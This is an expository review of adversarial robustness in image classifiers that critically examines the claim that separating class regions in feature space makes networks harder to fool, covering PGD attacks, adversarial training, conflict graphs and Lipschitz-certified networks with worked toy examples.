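# Reducing overlap between class regions in feature space to make classifiers more robust

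## What class regions are and what an attack does to them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. Even when a network is very accurate, someone who knows its weights can usually make it return a different label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust if its labels stay the same under such changes.

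Before assigning a label, a classifier network turns the image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* that classifiers are easy to fool mainly because the feature vectors of different classes lie close together. If they are right, training the classes further apart should make the classifier harder to fool, and a family of training methods is based on that hope.

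### The parts of a classifier

It is standard to split a classifier in two, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, do. The feature extractor $h$ is nearly the whole network. It maps an input $x$ to a feature vector $h(x)$, which is a point in feature space. The final linear layer then holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes a score for that class, the logit:

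$$z_k = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order.

Two classes tie where their logits are equal. Because the logits are linear in the features, the ties between two classes form a flat surface in feature space, which is a line if there are two features and a hyperplane if there are more. These surfaces are the decision boundaries, and they divide feature space into class regions, one for each label. The input space also has decision boundaries, made up of the inputs whose features lie on a boundary in feature space. These are rarely flat, because $h$ is nonlinear.

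A toy classifier makes this concrete. Let an image have just two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and let the classes be "left" (the left pixel is brighter) and "right". The feature extractor computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_2 - x_1)$$

and the final layer simply uses $h_1$ as the logit for "left" and $h_2$ as the logit for "right". The image $(0.55, 0.45)$ has features $(1.2, 0.8)$, so the answer is "left", with probability 0.60.

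Several distances can measure how safe that answer is. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 0.4. The feature margin is the distance from the feature vector to the nearest boundary in feature space. It equals the smallest ratio of a logit gap $z_i - z_j$ to the length of $w_i - w_j$, here $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$. If all the weight vectors are equally far from one another, the two margins are proportional, which is why papers often use the logit margin as a stand-in for the feature margin. But the attacker cares about the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the label. In the toy case it is 0.05 per pixel, since darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one by that much makes them equal. Deep networks have no known formula for the input margin, and computing it exactly is intractable in general.

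### Why the usual loss sets no margin

Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss. For an input whose true class is $y$, this is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

which is close to zero when the true class has a probability close to one. There is no distance anywhere in the formula. Mustafa and colleagues note that the loss "does not explicitly enforce any margin constraints" between class regions.

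Multiplying both weight vectors of the toy classifier by ten raises the logits from 1.2 and 0.8 to 12 and 8, and the loss on the example image drops from 0.51 to about 0.02. Yet every image keeps its label, and the attacker still needs a change of 0.05. Croce and Hein (2020) note more generally, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, that adding a constant to all the logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged, while rescaling them changes the loss without changing any decision. Cross-entropy training may still produce wide margins, but the loss can fall without them.

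Perfect accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes square images that each contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. A faint constant $a$ is added to every pixel of the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel of the horizontal class. A linear classifier that only adds up the pixels makes no mistakes on these images, but its input margin in Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{d}\,a$ for an image of $d$ pixels, which shrinks toward zero as $a$ does. No other error-free linear classifier has a larger average margin, because that average cannot exceed half the distance between the two class means. On two-by-two images with $a = 0.05$, the linear classifier's margin is 0.1, while a quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line also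 makes no mistakes and has a margin of about 0.71.

### One attack, step by step

Researchers compare classifiers under a fixed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. This limit, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, is measured in a stated norm. The most common is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

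The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised. It raises the loss on the true label in small steps (the "descent" is on the negative of the loss):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to determine, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the result lies outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

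Here is PGD on the toy classifier with its original weights, a budget of 0.08 and a step of 0.03.

| Step | Input | Features | Probability of "left" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.55, 0.45) | (1.20, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | (0.52, 0.48) | (1.08, 0.92) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.96, 1.04) | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.88, 1.12) | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The label flips at step 2. Step 3 would have led to $(0.46, 0.54)$, a change of 0.09 per pixel, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.08. The feature vector has crossed the line $h_1 = h_2$. Each pixel moved by 0.08 and each feature by 0.32, four times as far.

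The permitted inputs fill a small square around the original image, and the feature extractor maps that square to a rhombus around $(1.2, 0.8)$. This rhombus is the reachable set, meaning every feature vector the attacker can produce from this one image. Some papers call it the adversarial polytope. The attack works because one end of the rhombus crosses the boundary. With a budget of 0.04, the whole rhombus would stay inside the "left" region, and PGD would stop at $(0.51, 0.49)$.

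Real attacks look much the same. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With a budget of 4/255 and steps a quarter of that size, they needed a median of three steps to fool it. When an image was harder to attack, they found that PGD often ended up cycling through the same few points at the edge of the budget. Since each step depends only on the current point, a repeated point means that the attack will make no further progress and can be stopped. Some attacks, though, succeed only after thousands of steps.

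### Noise and mixtures are different tests

PGD searches for the worst change within the budget, so random noise of the same size is a far milder test. In the toy example, uniform noise within the budget of 0.08 flips the label in about 7% of draws. The gap between noise and attack is modest there because the example has only two pixels. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, the noise a classifier tolerates exceeds the worst-case change it tolerates by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. They also measured the gap on a linear classifier for handwritten 4s and 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest change that flipped the label had an average length of 0.08, while random noise could reach 0.97 before more than one draw in a hundred flipped it. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average.

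Mixed inputs are blends of two images from different classes. Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Between-class Learning for Image Classification*, form them as $r x_1 + (1-r) x_2$, with a random ratio $r$ between 0 and 1, and train the network to output the ratio. Unlike an adversarial example, a blend has no single correct label and isn't optimized to cause an error. It also changes the image far more than an attack is usually allowed to. An even blend of a black pixel and a white one shifts each by half the brightness range, while a typical attack limit of 8/255 allows a shift of about 3%.

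Tokozume and colleagues plotted the features of half-and-half blends of automobile and deer images, using a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The blends lay between the two classes. A blend therefore tests the space between two class regions, but only along a path fixed by the two images, whereas an attacker can move toward the nearest part of the boundary. A classifier could handle blends well and still fail against attacks.

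### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly both unmodified and under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, and proving that none of them changes the label is intractable for most networks, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly.

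That count is only an upper bound. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, explains that attacks over-estimate robustness, while verification methods, which try to prove that no permitted change can fool the classifier, under-estimate it.

An attack can fail even when the classifier is not robust. Croce and Hein describe one such failure, which follows from the scaling problem above. If the logits are large enough, $p_y$ rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better without changing the classifier's decisions. Researchers call this kind of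 false robustness gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one of them using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, minimises the size of the change to the input, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

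On the defence side, the main method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights using the loss on the perturbed images. The strength of the inner attack matters. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) recounts that networks trained against a fast single-step attack failed against PGD. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best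 a gradient-based attack can do, but granted that rare points with much higher loss could exist.

Their CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% under PGD. Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from the public benchmark RobustBench. Their average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 53.4%, and the most robust model reached 75.3%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On average, the 98 models had a clean accuracy 7.6 percentage points below that of the same or a similar architecture with ordinary training.

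### Measuring how far apart the classes are

Robust accuracy is a fact about inputs. To test the idea that separation helps, one also needs a number for separation in feature space, and two old statistics are in common use. Fisher's criterion is the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, use this form for two classes with means $\mu_0, \mu_1$ and variances $\sigma_0^2, \sigma_1^2$ (averaged over the features):

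$$F = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}$$

To compute the silhouette score, let $a$ be a point's average distance to the other points of its own class, and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other class. The point's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, and the average over all points lies between −1 and 1.

With one feature and two examples per class, suppose class A sits at 0 and 2 and class B at 6 and 8. The means are 1 and 7 and both variances are 1, so Fisher's criterion is $F = 36/2 = 18$. The point at 0 is $a = 2$ from the other point in its class and on average $b = 7$ from the points in class B, so its silhouette score is 0.71. The average over the four points is 0.66. If class A is instead at 0 and 4 and class B at 3 and 7, the classes overlap, and Fisher's criterion falls to about 1.1 and the average silhouette score to −0.15.

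Real features tend to lie between these cases. Sahoo and colleagues measured how well the features of two language models separated toxic comments from harmless ones. One model had a Fisher ratio of 4.23 and a silhouette score of 0.245, and the other had 3.12 and 0.198. By the usual rule of thumb, even a silhouette score of 0.25 indicates weak clustering, although high scores are harder to reach in higher dimensions.

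Multiplying every feature by ten changes neither statistic, although it makes the distances in feature space ten times larger. More importantly, neither formula includes the input. Both describe where unperturbed examples lie in feature space, but they don't measure how far a small change to the input can move them. *ROBY* (2020) proposes to estimate a network's robustness from the within-class and between-class statistics of its features, whereas *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) reports that within-class and between-class distances cannot directly serve as indicators of robustness. This disagreement, like the whole approach, depends on whether an attacker has to make a larger change to the input when the classes lie further apart in feature space.

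## The argument that overlapping class regions make a classifier vulnerable

Mustafa and colleagues believe that distance in feature space does force the attacker to make a larger change, and they argue for this by way of the reachable set. For an input $x$ and a budget $\epsilon$, they write it as

$$\mathcal{P}_\epsilon(x) = \{F(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

where $F$ computes the features at some layer, which may be a hidden layer well before the last. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already used the same construction for the set of logits an attacker can reach.

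If ordinary training leaves samples of different classes close together, their reachable sets are likely to overlap. According to the paper's Proposition 1, the less an input's reachable set overlaps with those of other classes, the less success an attacker has with the same budget. Proposition 2 gives a condition for complete safety. Let $\lambda$ be the largest distance from the centre of a reachable set to its outer edge. If the two closest samples of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, the reachable sets of different classes do not overlap and the attacker, in the paper's words, "cannot find a viable perturbation within the allowed budget". To reduce overlap, the paper proposes a training loss that draws each class toward its own centre and away from the others.

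Mustafa, Khan and colleagues repeat the argument in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, an extended version of their earlier paper. The main change to the propositions is that the second now assumes a convex reachable set, although they acknowledge in both versions that real reachable sets can be non-convex.

### Two meanings of overlap

"Overlap" can mean that the unperturbed features of different classes intermix, which Fisher's criterion and the silhouette score measure. It can also mean that the reachable sets of two differently labelled inputs intersect, as in the two propositions. The claim that classifiers are fragile because samples of different classes lie close together is about the first kind of overlap, but a network can keep unperturbed features well apart and still have reachable sets that intersect.

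Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, give an example. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network labelled 95% of clean test images correctly, so it must have kept the classes mostly apart. PGD reduced that accuracy to zero. When they plotted the features of attacked truck images that the network now called birds, these sat in the middle of the real birds. (The plots are two-dimensional projections, which distort distances, so "the middle" is approximate.)

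Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had measured something similar directly. They took a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, and looked for a slightly altered source whose features matched the guide's:

$$\min_I\ \|\phi(I) - \phi(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

Here $\phi$ computes the features, and $\delta$ was usually 10 brightness steps out of 255. The formula contains no labels, yet over 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. In a similar test on the same network, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space for 71% of pairs. The guide's reachable set includes its own features, because an attacker can leave the guide unchanged, so the reachable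 sets of two images that nobody would confuse nearly collide. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) also describes pairs of images that look completely different but have similar features, and notes that they are easy to construct from randomly chosen images.

So collisions or near-collisions are common in ordinary networks. That fits the propositions, but it raises a problem for the claim that overlap makes a classifier vulnerable, because an attacker who can move an image's features very close to those of a chosen image from another class gains little from the classes being close together.

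### The logic on a line

Suppose a network computes a single feature, and an attacker can move that feature anywhere in $[0,2]$ for an input of class A and anywhere in $[1,3]$ for an input of class B. The attacker can then set the feature to 1.5 for either input. Any final layer must give both inputs the same label at that value, so it misclassifies at least one of them. Overlap between the reachable sets is therefore enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

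Now let the intervals be $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$. A boundary at 1.5 makes both inputs safe. But if training has left the boundary at 0.5, the attacker can move A's feature to 0.8 and get the answer B, even though the sets are disjoint. Disjoint sets make a robust final layer possible but don't guarantee one, so the gloss on Proposition 2 is too strong. Wong and Kolter avoid this problem by comparing the reachable set with the decision boundary instead of with other reachable sets. They enclose the reachable set in a larger convex set and, for each wrong class, compute a lower bound on the true class's logit minus the wrong class's logit over that larger set. If every bound is positive, no permitted change can alter the label.

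A linear final layer also needs the sets to be arranged so that it can separate them. If a second A input reaches $[4,5]$, all three intervals are still disjoint, but B's lies between the two A intervals. A linear layer with one feature and two classes has only one threshold, so it cannot separate B's interval from both of A's.

Proposition 2 requires more than disjointness, but it has its own flaw when read literally, because a reachable set need not be centred on the unperturbed feature. For example, if the reachable sets are again $[0,2]$ and $[1,3]$ and the unperturbed features are 0 and 3, the attacker can only push the features toward each other. Each interval extends 1 from its centre, so $2\lambda = 2$. The features are 3 apart, which satisfies the condition, yet the sets overlap.

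The repair is to measure $\lambda$ from the unperturbed feature. Every perturbed feature then lies within $\lambda$ of its starting point and more than $\lambda$ from every sample of another class. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest unperturbed sample would be robust on those samples. But Mustafa and colleagues' classifiers pick the nearest class centre or use an ordinary softmax layer. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, class A has samples at 0 and 7, and class B has one at 11. If the class centres are the averages, 3.5 and 11, the boundary is at 7.25. The A sample at 7 is 4 away from the nearest B sample, twice the required distance, but an attacker can get it misclassified by moving it slightly more than 0.25.

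### The radius depends on training

The more serious difficulty is that $\lambda$ is a property of the trained network, so it can grow along with the margin. In the two-pixel classifier of the previous section, a budget of 0.08 lets the attacker move the features of the image $(0.55, 0.45)$ by up to 0.45, so Proposition 2 requires a distance of 0.91. The mirror image $(0.45, 0.55)$, which belongs to the other class, is only 0.57 away. Multiplying all the features by ten increases both distances tenfold, so the condition still fails. The guarantee depends on the ratio of margin to radius. Keeping the radius small requires limiting how fast the features change with the input, for example by bounding the network's Lipschitz constant.

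Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, estimated the width of reachable sets in ImageNet networks from 50 attacked versions of each of 100 images. At an attack budget of 8/255, the width grew through the layers of a ResNet50 (a common image network) with ordinary training, but stayed roughly stable in the same architecture after adversarial training. Fifty points are too few to trace a whole reachable set, but they are enough to show that its width varies with the training method. Width alone doesn't determine robustness, though. The sets also grew in networks with random noise built into an early stage, yet those networks resisted attacks better than the ordinary ResNet50.

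There is also evidence that the input margin can shrink as a classifier improves. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the average input margin after every epoch (one pass through the training data) on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. The same architectures kept much larger margins with adversarial training, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the decline. The researchers didn't track distances between features.

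Even a sound guarantee covers only the inputs that someone has checked. The distance between the two closest training samples doesn't constrain a new image, which may lie nearer the boundary or have a larger reachable set. Wong and Kolter's training method has the same limit. It yields guarantees for training images, but each new image needs its own check. That check may flag a harmless image, but it never misses an adversarial one within the perturbation budget. On MNIST, they proved that one network's test error stayed below 5.8% under any attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1.

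### Why volume is the wrong measure

Mustafa and colleagues define overlap in words as the volume of the intersection of two reachable sets, but their formula gives the intersection itself. The difference matters because shrinking the volume doesn't prevent errors. If A's interval stays at $[0,2]$ and B's moves from $[1,3]$ to $[1.9, 3.9]$, the length of the overlap falls from 1 to 0.1, but the final layer must still fail on one of the two inputs. If B's interval moves to $[2,4]$, the length is zero, but the single shared point still forces an error. In a hidden layer with more features than the input has pixel values, every reachable set has too few dimensions to have any volume, so by this measure no two sets overlap. Proposition 1 is plausible for an attacker who picks points at random, but PGD searches for points that cause errors.

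Real networks seem to be vulnerable in only a few directions, though an attacker needs just one. Mickisch and colleagues infer from the contrast between random noise and attacks that the boundary is close in a few directions and further away in most. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) orders directions from closest to the boundary to furthest, and finds that the distance grows most over the first few.

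### Counting collisions

A better approach is to count the pairs of inputs that collide. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, do this for problems with two classes. They hold the feature extractor $f$ fixed and ask how well any classifier on top of it could possibly do. Their conflict graph has a node for each labelled example, and it joins two examples of different classes if permitted changes to both can give them identical features. Let $q_u$ be the lowest probability that an attacker can force the classifier to give the correct label of example $u$. For every joined pair,

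$$q_u + q_v \le 1$$

because one feature vector gets only one set of probabilities. This is the point 1.5 again, applied to a whole dataset. If 1,000 examples include 200 colliding pairs with no member in common, then any classifier that outputs a single label will fail on at least 200 examples under attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any set of probabilities satisfying all these constraints, some classifier on top of $f$ achieves them. So if there are no collisions, a robust classifier exists for the examples in the graph, though it might not be a linear layer.

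The smallest budget that makes $u$ and $v$ collide is

$$\epsilon^*_f(u,v) = \min_{f(\tilde u) = f(\tilde v)} \max\big(\|u - \tilde u\|,\ \|v - \tilde v\|\big)$$

Without a feature extractor, the shortest way to make two inputs collide is to move both to their midpoint, so each moves half the distance between them. An extractor can reduce the distance they need to move but can't increase it. In one of the paper's examples, $f$ replaces negative coordinates with zero, as the common ReLU operation does, and the inputs are $(1,4)$ and $(9,-5)$. Half the distance between them is about 6.0. But moving the first input to $(4,0)$ and the second to $(4,-5)$ gives both the features $(4,0)$, and each input moves only 5.

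Unperturbed features alone do not determine the reachable sets. Suppose $f$ maps each point in the plane to its angle around the origin, so that all points on one ray from the origin have the same feature. With a budget of 1, an attacker can change the angle of a point at distance 2 from the origin by up to 30 degrees, but that of a point at distance 10 by less than 6. Therefore, no statistic of unperturbed features can determine whether the reachable sets overlap.

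In experiments on two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, researchers searched small networks layer by layer for collisions, where small perturbations give two inputs from different classes the same features. Every collision they found was real, so missed collisions could only make the resulting lower bound on the loss too low. The first linear layer of a fully connected network already raised the lowest achievable loss, and the ReLU after it raised it considerably further. The lowest achievable loss was higher in narrower networks and lower in adversarially trained ones. The first linear layer of a convolutional network, whose output has more dimensions than the image, did not raise it. Much of the increase thus comes from discarding information, because later layers cannot distinguish inputs that have the same features. It is unclear whether the same layers are responsible in much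 larger networks, because the search is slow and doesn't handle attention, a component of many current models.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study the extreme case in which a small change to the input can move the feature vector any distance, but only within a random line or low-dimensional plane through its starting point. They prove that if a classifier must always answer, an attacker succeeds with significant probability on at least one class, however far apart the classes lie.

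Separation becomes useful again if the classifier may abstain. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm labels a feature vector only if a training example lies close enough to it. A random line may run through the regions of many classes, but in a high-dimensional space it rarely passes near their training examples. The model is an abstraction, as they acknowledge, since real attackers cannot move a feature vector arbitrarily far and are not limited to random directions. Still, it points to the option to abstain, which the original argument leaves out. Mustafa and colleagues suggest treating any sample outside all the class regions as adversarial, but their prediction formula assigns every input to the nearest centre, and a softmax layer never abstains either.

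### Other versions of the argument

The idea that robustness requires distance between classes predates 2019. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that if linear or quadratic classifiers can barely distinguish two classes, none of them is robust, even if it is accurate. Their theorem is stated entirely in terms of inputs, so it doesn't depend on inferring from feature distances how far an attack must move an input.

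*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, by Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), first assumes that the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. The expected distance from an example to the boundary between two classes is then roughly half the distance between the class centres, provided these are well apart. If the centres can only be a limited distance from the origin, the smallest of these expected distances is largest when all the centres are equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. Pang and colleagues concede that images don't form round clouds in pixel space, so they train a network to produce such clouds in feature space and apply the result there. But the theorem then gives a distance in feature space, and no longer the size of the change an attacker must make to the image. Xu, Li and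 Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, arrive at the same training goals from what they call an intuitive perspective, taking features too close to the boundary as the main cause of vulnerability.

Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the broadest claim, that compact and well-separated classes are a general factor in robustness. Smith inferred this from the work of Mustafa and colleagues and a few similar papers, then interpreted other results the same way. For example, Smith argued that defensive distillation, a training method that in effect multiplies the logits by a constant, increases the separation between classes. This example counts against the claim, because multiplying the logits changes no decision, and Wong and Kolter had already listed distillation among the defences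 that later attacks defeated. Smith presented the general factor as a hypothesis and left testing it to future work.

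## How distance in feature space relates to distance in the input

Distance between classes protects an input only if the attacker cannot cover that distance cheaply, which depends on how fast the network's outputs change with its input. Take an input $x$ that the classifier assigns to class $y$, and a rival class $j$. Let $g(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$ be the gap between their logits, and let $m$ be its value at $x$. Suppose the gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input:

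$$|g(x+\delta) - g(x)| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

In the worst case, the whole change goes toward closing the gap, which leaves

$$g(x+\delta) \ge m - L\,\|\delta\|$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < m/L$, so no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ lets class $j$ overtake class $y$. With several rival classes, the safe radius is the smallest of their $m/L$ ratios.

With $m = 4$ and $L = 20$, the radius is 0.2. Multiplying all the features and the final layer's constants $b_k$ by ten increases the gap to 40, but the gap also changes ten times as fast, so $L = 200$ and the radius is still 0.2. A wider gap can even come with a smaller radius. With $m = 8$ and $L = 50$, the radius is 0.16.

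The same reasoning applies to the feature margin. If the feature extractor moves features by at most $L_h$ per unit of input change, an attacker who wants to push a feature vector across the whole feature margin must change the input by at least

$$\frac{\text{feature margin}}{L_h}$$

In the two-pixel classifier, the feature margin is 0.28 and features move at most four times as far as the pixels in Euclidean distance, so the pixels must move at least 0.28/4 = 0.07 for the features to cross the margin. This is exactly the length of the shortest change that makes the two pixels equal. The product $L_h\,\epsilon$ also bounds $\lambda$, the radius in Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee, if $\lambda$ is measured from the unperturbed feature.

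In general, $m/L$ is only a lower bound on the input margin, because $L$ has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space and the classifier may be much flatter around $x$. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a version of the theorem with a local Lipschitz constant. Its training method targets both parts of the ratio by raising the logit margin and penalising changes in the output probabilities under random perturbations. This penalty controls average sensitivity rather than the worst-case sensitivity that an attacker looks for.

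Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, also combine separation with stability. One part of their loss makes each class compact and moves it away from the decision boundaries in feature space. Another pulls the features of noisy images toward those of clean images in the same class. They prove that compactness alone or separation alone can lead to trivial solutions that don't improve the classifier. They report gains on images with random occlusions or reduced resolution, which are not adversarial perturbations.

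### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but the product of the individual layers' constants is an easy upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1.

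The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too high a bound on how much the network can stretch distances, because the layers don't all stretch the same directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, although the two layers together leave every input unchanged. This overestimate compounds over many layers. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous.

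The alternative is to build the network so that the bound is small and reasonably tight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, describes the usual method, which is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Orthogonal weight matrices do this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Some methods add the penalty $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ to the training loss, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Most compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that guarantees a constant of at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the optimiser so that each training step keeps the matrices orthogonal.

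Once $L$ is known, a logit margin becomes a certificate, meaning a proof that no change below some size can alter the label. For the Euclidean norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because $L$ here bounds the movement of the whole logit vector. If that vector moves a distance $r$, one logit can fall by $r/\sqrt{2}$ while another rises by the same amount, which shrinks the gap between them by $\sqrt{2}\,r$. The calculation needs only one evaluation of the network, and it guarantees that the label is stable but not that it is correct.

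Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a logit margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a logit margin of only 0.34. The second network's margin is thirty times smaller, but an attacker has to move the image more than three times as far to change its predicted class.

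Fixing $L$ at 1 also forces a network trained with a margin loss to move the boundary away from the training images, whereas an unconstrained network can increase its logit gaps just by scaling up its weights. A common loss subtracts $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so the true class must win by at least the margin needed for a certificate at radius $\epsilon$.

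If two inputs at distance $D$ receive different labels, their certified radii can add up to at most $D$, since otherwise some point between them would need both labels. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced a network called BRONet, reports that limited capacity also prevents Lipschitz-bounded networks from learning large margins. BRONet's loss therefore reduces the reward for images whose margin already exceeds the target, leaving more capacity for the rest.

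### How much the certificates guarantee

The table shows Hu and colleagues' figures for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a certificate at the given $\ell_2$ budget. Some versions of the network were trained on extra images from a generative model.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
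|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026), 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026), 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy. A separately trained version reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a budget of 1 and 41.0% clean accuracy. The previous Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 1.

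These budgets are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker who spreads an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 evenly over them can change each by only 0.65 of a brightness step. The standard $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, about twelve times as much. So the 81.7% in the table isn't comparable with the 75.3% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack.

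Other certification methods work at $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The best CIFAR-10 results the BRONet paper lists for them are 62.7% at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, although it wasn't trained for that norm.

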